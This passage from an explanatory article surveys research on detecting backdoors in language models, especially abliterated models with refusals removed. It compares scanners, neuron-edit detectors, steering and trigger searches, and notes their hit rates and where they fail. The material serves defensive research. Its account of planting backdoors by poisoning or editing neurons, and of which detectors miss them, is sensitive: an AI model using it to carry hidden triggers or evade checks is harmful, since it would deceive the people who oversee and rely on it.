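Other detectors look for traces of the backdoor in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that uses techniques for extracting training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and these techniques can make them reproduce some of that text. The scanner also uses distinctive patterns that appear in the model's outputs and attention heads when the trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the same scanner.

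Removing refusals does not necessarily erase memorised text, so this scanner could in principle work on an abliterated model, but it would have little to extract if the attacker never trained the model on poisoned examples. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues created backdoors by directly editing fewer than ten neurons, and used AI agents to build detectors for these edits. Without a reference model, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the unedited ones.

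That false-alarm rate is a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 9,000 abliterated models contained this kind of backdoor and the detectors worked equally well on them. The detectors would flag about nine of the ten, along with roughly 870 models without one. This could narrow a search, but each flagged model would need further checks.

Another approach searches for hidden behaviours by steering a model in many directions without specifying what to look for. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes using this approach to detect a backdoor in a simple arithmetic task, in both the base and chat versions of a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. Detection therefore doesn't always require a safety-trained model. Qin, Hua and colleagues extended related methods to reconstruct a trigger when the planted behaviour is already known, which worked for toy backdoors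 but not in more realistic settings.

Detecting a backdoor may require knowing what behaviour the attacker planted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know the attacker's goal, because a search for any input that changes a model's behaviour would produce too many false alarms. Ordinary models already respond to countless harmless cues, such as an instruction to reply in Spanish.

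Researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and tried to recover the triggers. The size of the refusal direction differed too little between clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. Searching for text that stops a model from refusing mostly found generic jailbreaks, and two versions of this search never recovered the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each word disrupts the link between refusal and the weights that produce it, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

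Searches like these would be much less useful on an abliterated model, which refuses so rarely that almost any text might seem to stop refusals. The backdoors changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by between −7.5 and +10 points, but abliteration also lowers scores on this test, so a lower score could come from either. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the paper behind the post, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

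| Detection method | Depends on refusals | Needs a trusted reference |
|---|---|---|
| BEAT | Yes | No |
| Searching for text that stops refusals | Yes | No |
| Weight directions | No | Yes |
| Neuron comparison | No | Yes |
| Extracting memorised poison | No | No |
| Detecting edited neurons | No | No |
| Unsupervised steering | No | No |

The methods in the last three rows avoid both obstacles that abliteration creates, but they may be less accurate on abliterated models than on ordinary ones. Removing refusals changes activations and outputs throughout a model, and a detector could flag those changes as a backdoor. To measure that risk, researchers need abliterated models known to be free of backdoors. They can make these by removing refusals from trusted models themselves, then plant backdoors in some of the copies and compare the detector's scores on the clean and backdoored copies.
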